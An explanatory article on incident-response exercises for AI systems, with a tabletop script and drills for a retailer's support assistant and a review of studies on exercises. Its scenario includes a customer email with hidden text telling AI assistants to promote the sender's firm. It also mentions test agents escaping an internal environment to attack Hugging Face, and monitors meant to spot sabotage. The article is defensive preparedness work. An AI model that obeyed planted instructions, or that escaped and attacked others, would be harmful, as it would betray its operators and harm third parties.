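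Before the playbook came out in January 2025, CISA held another exercise to test a draft of it, with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. CISA says Scale AI hosted the exercise. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, probably around 100 of them in this one. The series page doesn't provide a scenario for it.

Little is public about the lessons. Romans said the June exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. That result is modest but useful, as the unread email in Australia suggests. Afterward, a participant from Cisco stressed information sharing, trust and the security of open-source models and libraries. Most of the other comments are praise from participating companies in CISA's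 own press release. One of them may have been written before the exercise, since it mentions insights "we will gain" even though the release came out the day after.

CISA publishes full reports on some exercises, such as *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), but appears to have published none for the two AI exercises. Readers can see the playbook that resulted, but not which parts of it the players changed or whether any company found that its own plan didn't work.

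### A three-hour exercise for the support assistant

The retailer's exercise tests whether its staff can stop part of the assistant, and later restart it, without knowing what caused the incident. It has four objectives: the duty manager decides about refunds within ten minutes, somebody stops a harmful action within five minutes, nobody announces a cause until the evidence distinguishes it from the alternatives, and the team keeps working when a supplier doesn't answer.

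Five people play themselves. The facilitator plays everyone outside the company, and a recorder writes down the time of each decision.

| Player | Can decide | Private card |
|---|---|---|
| Duty manager | Whether refunds restart after the daily limit | You can't reach the managing director |
| Head of customer service | What staff tell customers | On Friday your team invited 600 customers with late parcels to write in |
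| Developer | How to switch off parts of the assistant | The log shows a new model version from 23:10 on Friday |
| Finance lead | Whether to cancel a payment | The payment company can cancel today's refunds until 18:00 |
| Managing director | Spending, contracts and public statements | You are on a train without a signal and join at 12:30, story time |

The first 15 minutes go to introductions and rules. Players mention what is on their card only when somebody asks a question the card answers. The script assumes that refunds stay off after the first event. If the manager restarts them, the facilitator reports another €600 in refunds within minutes and asks again.

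| Time in the room | What the players learn | Decision | Evidence for those who ask | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | Saturday, 10:40. The refund tool has stopped itself at the daily limit of €3,000. | Does the duty manager let it run again? | 75 automatic refunds, averaging €40, all filed as "damaged". A whole day usually comes to about €2,000. | A decision within ten minutes, and three possible causes on the board |
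| 0:35 | 11:05. One of the 75 emails contains hidden text addressed to AI assistants. | Does the team treat this as an attack and tell anyone outside? | The text asks assistants to recommend the sender's firm. The other 74 emails have no hidden text. | Somebody checks the other emails before anyone names a cause |
| 0:55 | 11:30. Refunds are off, but the assistant is telling customers that their money is on its way. It sends another such reply every two minutes. | Who stops the replies, and how? | 25 false promises since 10:40. Software passes on "approved" even when no payment has gone out. | The replies stop within five minutes, without a call for permission |
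| 1:10 | 12:30. The model provider's status page shows no problem. Its support form promises an answer in two working days, and the contact named in the contract has left. | What does the team do without the provider? | The change of model version on Friday night | A plan that works without the provider, with a time to review it |
| 1:40 | 15:00. Staff have read 20 of the 75 emails. In 14 of them, the customer complained only of a late parcel. | Which refunds does finance cancel, and does the company owe anyone a report? | For a late parcel, the rules allow only the €6 delivery charge. The chance to cancel ends at 18:00. | Staff read the other 55 before finance cancels anything, and somebody writes down why a report is or isn't due |
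| 2:05 | Monday, 08:30. 120 refund requests are waiting. The developer has gone back to the old model version, which filed 50 test emails correctly. | Do refunds restart? | The provider still hasn't answered, and may withdraw the old version | Written conditions for restarting and for stopping again, and a lower daily limit |

A ten-minute break falls at 1:30, and the debrief takes the last half hour.

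Only the facilitator knows that the loss came from a fault, not an attack. Customers with late parcels wrote in because the company had invited them to. Overnight, the provider had changed the model, and the new version classified most of their complaints as "damaged", which entitles the customer to a full refund. If the first 20 emails are typical, about 52 customers each received €34 too much, or nearly €1,800 in total.

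At 10:40 the evidence fits fraud equally well. No automatic refund exceeds €50 on any day, because larger refunds wait for a member of staff. I expect at least one player to mistake this limit for a sign of fraud by somebody who knows where staff approval begins.

The hidden text is the false lead. It is a real attempt to influence a model, and a team that has read about prompt injection will want to stop looking once it finds the text. But the model that reads emails can only fill in a form with three fields, none of which can hold praise for somebody's firm, and one email can't explain 75 refunds. If the first thing the managing director hears, at 12:30, is that hackers have broken in, the recorder should note who said so and on what evidence.

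The false promises add time pressure, which CISA's scenario lacks. The facilitator puts a clock on the table and marks another false promise every two minutes while the players talk. If they stop the replies after five minutes, two or three more customers have received a false promise. After 15 minutes, seven or eight have. A group that spends the time debating whether the fault is serious, or looking for the one person who knows where the switch is, has found a gap that a written plan would not have shown.

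The provider never calls back, however often the players ask. Some groups find this unfair, but a small company may have no way to reach its provider on a Saturday. The team should not spend the afternoon waiting, because it can handle refunds by hand or switch to another model it has already tested. For a longer exercise on suppliers, the retailer could adapt a free package on supplier compromise from CISA (2024), which leaves blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

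In the afternoon, the players have to plan around the deadline. At two minutes each, one person can read the remaining 55 emails in 110 minutes and finish at 16:50. Cancelling everything would be quicker but would also take money from customers whose parts really arrived broken. The assistant has sent no personal data to the wrong person, so the retailer probably doesn't have to notify the data-protection authority. The recorder checks whether the players wrote down their reason for not notifying it, which the retailer would need if the facts changed later.

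Monday's question has no single right answer. Even if all fifty test emails were handled correctly, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At 75 requests, that could mean four or five overpayments a day, totalling about €150. Restarting with a €1,000 limit seems reasonable to me, and so does waiting a day for more tests. A team that restarts because the queue is long, without saying what would make it stop again, has not succeeded.

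The exercise should end with a list like this one, which assumes that the players had some trouble.

| Gap | Owner | Due | Proof that somebody has closed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer could stop the replies | Developer | 15 January | The duty manager does it alone on the test copy in under five minutes |
| The assistant promises money while refunds are off | Developer | 22 January | With the tool off, 50 test replies mention no payment |
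| No weekend contact at the provider | Managing director | 29 January | Somebody at the provider answers a call on a Sunday |
| The duty manager didn't know about Friday's mailing | Head of customer service | 8 January | The next large mailing appears in the weekend notes |

The retailer can reuse the script with a different ending. If 60 of the 75 emails contain hidden text about refunds, players who rely on last year's answer will be wrong.

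### The AI companies' "day after" exercises

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by AI. They assume a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and plan for how the public and politicians would turn against them. According to Curi, the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws that leaders would reach for afterwards.

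OpenAI confirmed only that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many unnamed industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but their forecast doesn't show whether the exercises are any good.

| | Support assistant | CISA, June 2024 | AI companies, as reported |
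|---|---|---|---|
| Opening situation | Refunds stop and nobody knows why | Attackers interfere with AI systems | A disaster has already happened |
| Main decision | What to stop and when to restart | What to share, and with whom | What to tell lawmakers and the public |
| Pace | Minutes, then two days | 64 days | Not public |
| What outsiders can check | The whole script | The scenario, but no report on the results | One company statement and unnamed insiders |

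Planning for the political aftermath is reasonable, since a company that caused a blackout would have to answer to Congress, and lawmakers would want facts quickly. But the most valuable decisions come earlier, while somebody can still limit the damage. Curi's report mentions no exercise on those decisions, though the companies may well hold some in private. Both have systems that such an exercise could test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule and says that Anthropic is focusing more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. An outsider would learn more from how long the person on call took to pause a system in OpenAI's last exercise than from anything the company plans to tell Congress.

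### How exercises go wrong

Many exercises have no objective. Brian Donohue, a researcher at the security company Daylight Security, told Hurley that people hold them because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result. The retailer's exercise would have the same problem without the last column of the events table, because nobody could say whether taking five minutes or 25 to stop the replies was good enough.

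An implausible plot gives players an excuse not to take part. If the story began with the assistant copying itself to other companies' servers, the developer would spend the first 20 minutes explaining, correctly, that the assistant has no tool for this. Foard's advice is that "we're not writing a movie script". An exercise can still include unlikely events. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, has used a chief information officer stuck in a lift, and before July 2026 most people would probably have laughed at a plot in which 700 test agents attack Hugging Face. To judge plausibility, the retailer can check whether each event follows a path in its flow table and keep those that do, however odd they sound.

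The people who make the decisions are often too busy to attend and send a deputy, so the exercise tests the deputy's guess about what they would decide. The retailer's script deliberately keeps the managing director out of the first three events to find out what the others are willing to do without her. This works only because she joins afterwards and says whether she would have backed them. If the real duty manager doesn't attend at all, the facilitator should postpone the exercise.

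An exercise loses most of its value if nobody follows up on its findings. NIST advises the facilitator and the recorder to read the results of earlier exercises before a new one, so they can at least spot recurring gaps. If the retailer still has no weekend contact at its provider next year, discussing the silent supplier again won't help, and the managing director has to renegotiate the contract or look for another provider.

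## Technical drills, joint simulations and what exercises achieve

In the retailer's tabletop exercise, the duty manager can say "I'd switch off the refund tool", and the facilitator carries on as if refunds had stopped. Nobody finds out whether the manager's password still works or whether payments already in the queue go out anyway. A technical drill, which is a timed rehearsal of one response task on real or copied systems, can test both. Discussion is also a poor test of whether staff can revoke a key, rebuild an index or reconstruct a conversation from the logs, because players tend to repeat what the plan says.

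CoSAI recommends running drills in log analysis, incident containment and recovery, and measuring response times during them. It sets no target times, so the retailer has to choose its own.

### Four drills for the support assistant

| Drill | Starting state | Target | Measurement | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the refund tool | The test copy pays an invented refund every 30 seconds. The duty manager works alone from the playbook. | 5 minutes | Time from the alert to the last payment in the test ledger | A payment reaches the live ledger, or 20 minutes pass |
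| Revoke a stolen key | A script plays the thief and reads an invented order every ten seconds with a copied key. | 15 minutes | Time to the script's last successful read, and time until the honest user of the key is working again | A live service fails, or an hour passes |
| Rebuild the index | A full-size copy of the index contains one altered manual. Staff have a clean version from ten days ago and a list of 200 later changes. | 4 hours | Time until 30 test questions fetch the right passages, and the number of later changes lost | The job tries to write to the live index, the bill passes €200, or eight hours pass |
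| Find affected customers | The logs hold 13,500 invented conversations, and 54 of them used the altered manual. Only the drill leader has the list. | 1 hour | Time to a final list, customers missed, and customers wrongly included | Anybody opens a real customer's record, or three hours pass |

Every stopping rule includes a time limit and a sign that the drill has touched something real. If the drill leader has to stop a drill, the result counts as a miss.

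In the first drill, timing ends at the last payment, not when the manager clicks the switch. If the payment software has already accepted ten requests, it may pay all ten after the tool is off. Each automatic refund is limited to €50, so five minutes at this rate would cost at most €500, which the retailer can tolerate.

The second drill may show that a token keeps working after somebody disables the account behind it, because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time. The retailer's per-customer tokens last an hour. If a thief has just obtained one, the team could follow the playbook perfectly and still miss the 15-minute target by 45 minutes. The retailer would then have to shorten the tokens' life or make the database check a list of cancelled tokens.

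For the index, the retailer can estimate the minimum time before it sets a target. If 40,000 documents yield ten passages each and the software processes 50 passages a second, the processing takes

400,000 / 50 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

That leaves less than two hours of the target to find the clean version, restore the later changes and test. A team that has never done this will probably need longer.

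### A fast switch and a slow search

Suppose the retailer runs the first and last drills on the same morning. The duty manager disables the refund tool, and the last payment appears 3 minutes 40 seconds after the alert. Seven invented refunds have gone out in that time, and the team has met its target.

The search for affected customers takes 2 hours 25 minutes. The team spends 15 minutes getting into the log server, because one of the two people with access is on leave and the other's password has expired. Matching passages to conversations takes 100 minutes, and checking the list takes 30. The final list has 51 names, but five of those customers never received anything from the altered manual, and eight who did are missing.

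The retailer's logging plan required a conversation number in every record, but the retrieval software kept its own log, which contained only the time and the name of the passage. The team had to match this log to the other records by time and guess whenever two conversations overlapped. A discussion would not have revealed the problem, because everyone taking part believed the logs followed the plan.

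More practice wouldn't get the team under the one-hour target, because matching alone took 100 minutes. The developer has to add the conversation number to the retrieval log and save a query that lists every conversation in which a given passage appeared. A third person needs access to the logs, and somebody should test all three passwords each month.

The new number won't appear in logs that already exist. Until those expire, the team should include every customer who might have received the passage. An unnecessary warning takes a customer a minute to read, while one of the eight missing customers could run a pump at a dangerous pressure. The target is an hour for the same reason, although data-protection law would allow three days to report to the authority.

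The retailer should repeat the drill with a different manual and a new list, since the team now knows to look for 54 people. The time of 3 minutes 40 seconds comes from one person on one morning, so the retailer should repeat that measurement too. If six people take turns as weekend duty manager, all six should try it, and the retailer should plan around the slowest time.

### Attackers and responders in the same exercise

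A combined exercise also tests whether anybody notices the attack, whereas in a drill the team already knows that something has happened. Testers attack a copy of the assistant while responders watch its logs and alerts, with simulated conversations from legitimate users running in the background. CoSAI suggests simulating prompt injection and data poisoning, and practising the response to someone copying a model through its answers, though the last of these matters little to a retailer that rents its model.

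The loss from a steady attack depends on how long both detection and containment take:

loss = refunds per minute × average refund × (minutes to detect + minutes to contain)

Suppose testers obtain a false €40 refund every two minutes, the responders notice after 90 minutes, and the duty manager takes another four to contain the problem. At 0.5 refunds per minute, the loss is 0.5 × €40 × 94 = €1,880. Halving the containment time would save €40, while halving the detection time would save €900, so the retailer would gain more from better alerts than from a faster switch. OpenAI had the opposite problem on 19 July, when an alert came early but more than five hours passed before anybody began to stop the runs.

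Afterwards, the testers give the responders a list of every attack and when it happened, and the two groups look up each one together. If an attack left no trace in the logs, the developer has to log more. If it left a trace but raised no alert, somebody has to write a new alert rule. If it raised an alert that nobody read, there may already be too many rules.

Exercises should be scored so that responders can't win by switching everything off. In Defence Cyber Marvel, a British-led military exercise, attacking teams try to break into networks that defending teams protect. Garside, of the security firm Elastic, says a separate team scores the defenders partly on keeping systems available and detecting attacks. The retailer could likewise subtract points for every honest customer who has to wait for an answer.

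The largest exercise of this kind is Locked Shields, run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part this year, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The organisers first hold a smaller rehearsal, with 16 defending teams this year, to check that the environment and scenarios work. Two players describe the rehearsal on software company Dynatrace's community site, and one of them has played in a joint AI research team that included the organisers. A small company should rehearse too, because a broken test ledger would ruin its first drill.

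*179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026), from US Army Cyber Command, describes an exercise in which soldiers practised defending networks used to move and supply troops, control airfields and support medical care. The AI was apparently one of the defenders' tools, so the soldiers were learning to work with it rather than practising how to respond when an AI component is compromised.

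### Joint simulations with a provider and a government

The retailer has only some of the evidence. It knows what a customer wrote and what the assistant did, but the model provider knows which model version handled each request, and a government agency may know that other companies have the same problem. A joint simulation gives each party only its own evidence and measures how long they take to combine it.

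A good first task is to trace one conversation. The retailer sends the provider the details of an invented conversation and asks it to find the matching request and preserve the record. The provider can't look up the retailer's conversation number because it uses its own request numbers. If the retailer never stored those, the provider may have to search by time, as the retailer's team did in the drill. The organizers should record when a person at the provider first answers, when the provider finds the request, and whether the two companies' records of the model's output match.

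FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, draws lessons from JATEC, a joint NATO and Ukrainian training centre. Participants had difficulty synchronising their responses across several time zones, which the brief treats as a reason to practise more often. If the retailer's provider is in California, an alert sent at 10:00 in Paris arrives at 01:00 local time, so at least one simulation should start at 10:00 Paris time.

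Exercises should also include the organisation that the AI system harms, and some should begin with that organisation. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that AI companies are planning for events such as a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test environment. In July, Hugging Face disclosed such an attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A simulation that starts with an alert inside the AI provider would skip the stage when the victim is investigating and doesn't know whom to call.

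CISA's exercises with companies and other agencies were discussions, so they couldn't test whether anyone could find a record. A small retailer can't expect an agency to join its simulation, but a trade association might persuade an agency to join one for 50 members. On its own, the retailer can send its provider's emergency contact a message clearly marked as a test and time the reply. It should use a stand-in for the data-protection authority, because a false report could waste the authority's time or start a real investigation.

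### Announced or by surprise, on a copy or live

An announced drill shows how well the team performs when it is prepared. That is enough to find faults such as an expired password or a switch that doesn't work, and people are calmer about reporting what went wrong. An unannounced drill also tests whether the alert reaches someone on a Sunday and whether that person believes it.

In a surprise drill, somebody may call the police, warn real customers or cut off a supplier. After two false alarms, staff may assume that the third is another drill. To limit these risks, the retailer can announce the week but not the hour. One person who knows about the drill listens in and intervenes before any message leaves the company. Everyone also knows a fixed phrase that signals a real incident and ends the drill at once.

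A team can make mistakes on a copy of the system without harming the live one, but copies differ from the live system in ways that affect a drill's result. A copy may hold a tenth of the data, or give the duty manager permissions that he doesn't have on the live system. The team should therefore pass each drill on a copy first, then try a small version on the live system where that is safe.

- **Refund tool.** Early on a Sunday, the manager switches off the live tool for ten minutes, and staff queue any honest requests. The retailer places a €1 order from its own card beforehand and checks that a refund for it fails.
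- **Keys.** The developer creates a spare key for the drill and revokes that one.
- **Logs.** Somebody holds a marked test conversation with the assistant a week earlier, and the team has to find it.
- **Index.** The team rebuilds only a copy, because a mistake in the live index could give customers wrong answers.

### How often to exercise

CoSAI advises holding a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time and people from several departments. It offers no evidence that four a year work better than two. Hurley notes that rules on payment cards and American health data require regular tests of response plans, but these tests needn't be full tabletop exercises.

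For the retailer, four three-hour sessions with five players, a facilitator and a recorder would take 84 working hours a year. Preparation takes longer. NIST estimates a month for a simple exercise, so writing four new ones would occupy someone for a third of the year. Reusing a script saves most of that work. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) found that running an existing scenario with a new group took little effort beyond changing details and correcting what had gone badly. The retailer would have the same players every time, so it would also have to change the ending.

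Short drills should be more frequent, because software changes more often than the people who decide about it. Suppose an update breaks the refund switch at some random moment between two drills that are *T* days apart. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for

*T* / 2 days

That is about 45 days with quarterly drills and about 15 with monthly drills. An automatic test after every software update would find this fault the same day, but it wouldn't show whether the duty manager remembers where the switch is.

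I suggest the retailer run one full tabletop exercise a year and a shorter one every six months, with the shorter one using an old script with a new cause. It would practise the refund switch monthly and the other three drills twice a year, and repeat the relevant drill whenever it connects a new tool, changes provider or appoints a new duty manager. A bank with hundreds of AI components and staff on call around the clock could well justify CoSAI's quarterly schedule. These intervals are judgements too, and nobody appears to have tested them.

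### What the research measures

The purpose of an exercise is to help participants handle later incidents better. They may also enjoy it, perform well in it or learn something from it, but success in one of these four doesn't imply success in another.

Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, studied how 23 teams, with 76 learners in total, performed during an exercise run in five sessions in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each exercise lasted about 90 minutes and had up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious address or reporting the findings. The researchers ranked the level of thinking each milestone required, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and compared it with the highest level in the team's emails. For example, if a team had to judge whether to notify an agency but only sent thanks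 for the information, it would score a mismatch.

The odds of completing the milestone fell by 35% for each step of mismatch. If a well-matched team had a 70% chance, one step of mismatch would reduce it to about 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 10% to 52%, and the factors in this model explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The scoring may also have made the result less accurate, because Borchers and colleagues treated a missing email as a full mismatch, even though they note that most milestones without emails were simple tasks that didn't need one.

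A second model used records of the teams' actions and the text of their emails. Given one completed and one uncompleted milestone, it ranked the completed one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model could help an instructor notice a struggling team. The study was correlational, so it doesn't show that changing a team's emails would help the team succeed. The researchers also didn't test what participants had learned.

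Vykopal and colleagues report 24 lessons from 25 exercises run between October 2024 and March 2026 on INJECT, the platform that Borchers and colleagues also used. The lessons come from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors. Teams of three worked best, because some members of larger teams stopped taking part. Some exercises stalled when trainees missed an action that the designer had thought obvious. Trainees consistently wanted more time to discuss their decisions afterwards, which is when the researchers believe most of the learning happens.

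The paper counts 743 trainees, but four of the exercise types took place in the same course over the same two years, with about 110 people each. If those were largely the same students, the number of different people is closer to 400. Most were undergraduates, who don't have to defend an employer's systems. The paper also mentions six ransomware exercises that other researchers ran with 90 decision-makers from various sectors. These participants also found the exercises valuable but too short, but their feedback is still a measure of satisfaction.

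Language models now play some roles in exercises. In *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), students investigated simulated security alerts for about 90 minutes and could question a model playing five invented teams, such as network staff. Ordinary software determined what each team knew, and the model had instructions not to reveal whether an alert was real. Some students found the model's answers useful, while others found them vague or inconsistent.

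Fifty students took the same ten-question test before and after the exercise. The average score rose from 6.50 to 7.38, but most of the gain came from 19 postgraduates in information security, whose average rose from 6.00 to 7.95. The 11 management undergraduates gained only 0.09 points in knowledge, yet their confidence rose the most, by 0.62 on a five-point scale. A company that asked its staff only whether they felt better prepared could mistake such a rise in confidence for learning. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice, and the students were not tested again later to see whether it lasted.

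Anwar and Liu (2025), in *AgentBnB*, tested a computer version of an incident-response card game, with a model playing the other team members. The four participants, all graduate students, answered three quiz questions correctly, but nobody had tested them beforehand, and one failed an attention check. They rated their willingness to use the computer version at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 2.25 for the cards alone. But they hadn't used the cards in the study, and for the rating they had to imagine preparing alone with the card game, which the questionnaire described as needing a group and a facilitator. The trial shows that the software runs, but it provides almost no evidence about learning.

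| Study | Satisfaction | Performance in the exercise | Knowledge | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borchers and colleagues, 76 learners | Not reported | Milestones completed | Not tested | Not measured |
| Vykopal and colleagues, 743 attendances | Questionnaires | Logged and used to improve the exercises | Not tested | Not measured |
| Higgins and colleagues, 50 students | Engagement of 4.53 out of 5 | Decisions recorded but not evaluated | Up 0.88 points out of 10 | Not measured |
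| Anwar and Liu, 4 students | Preferred the computer version | Logged as background only | All scored 3 out of 3, with no earlier test | Not measured |

In all four cases, people who had built the software helped evaluate it. The exercises concerned ordinary security incidents, such as phishing and stolen data, even where a language model was involved. No published study appears to examine whether exercises improve an organisation's response to later AI incidents.

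Such a study would be hard to do. Suppose companies that exercise contain 70% of serious incidents within an hour and other companies contain 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

If one company in ten had a serious AI incident each year, researchers would have to follow about 1,800 companies for a year to test whether exercises improve incident response. They would also have to choose at random which companies held exercises, because well-run companies probably hold more of them and respond better anyway.

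The retailer can make a much smaller comparison by timing its response to minor real incidents the same way it times its drills. If the duty manager takes four minutes to disable a tool in January's drill but 25 when the courier's service fails in March, the drill was too easy.
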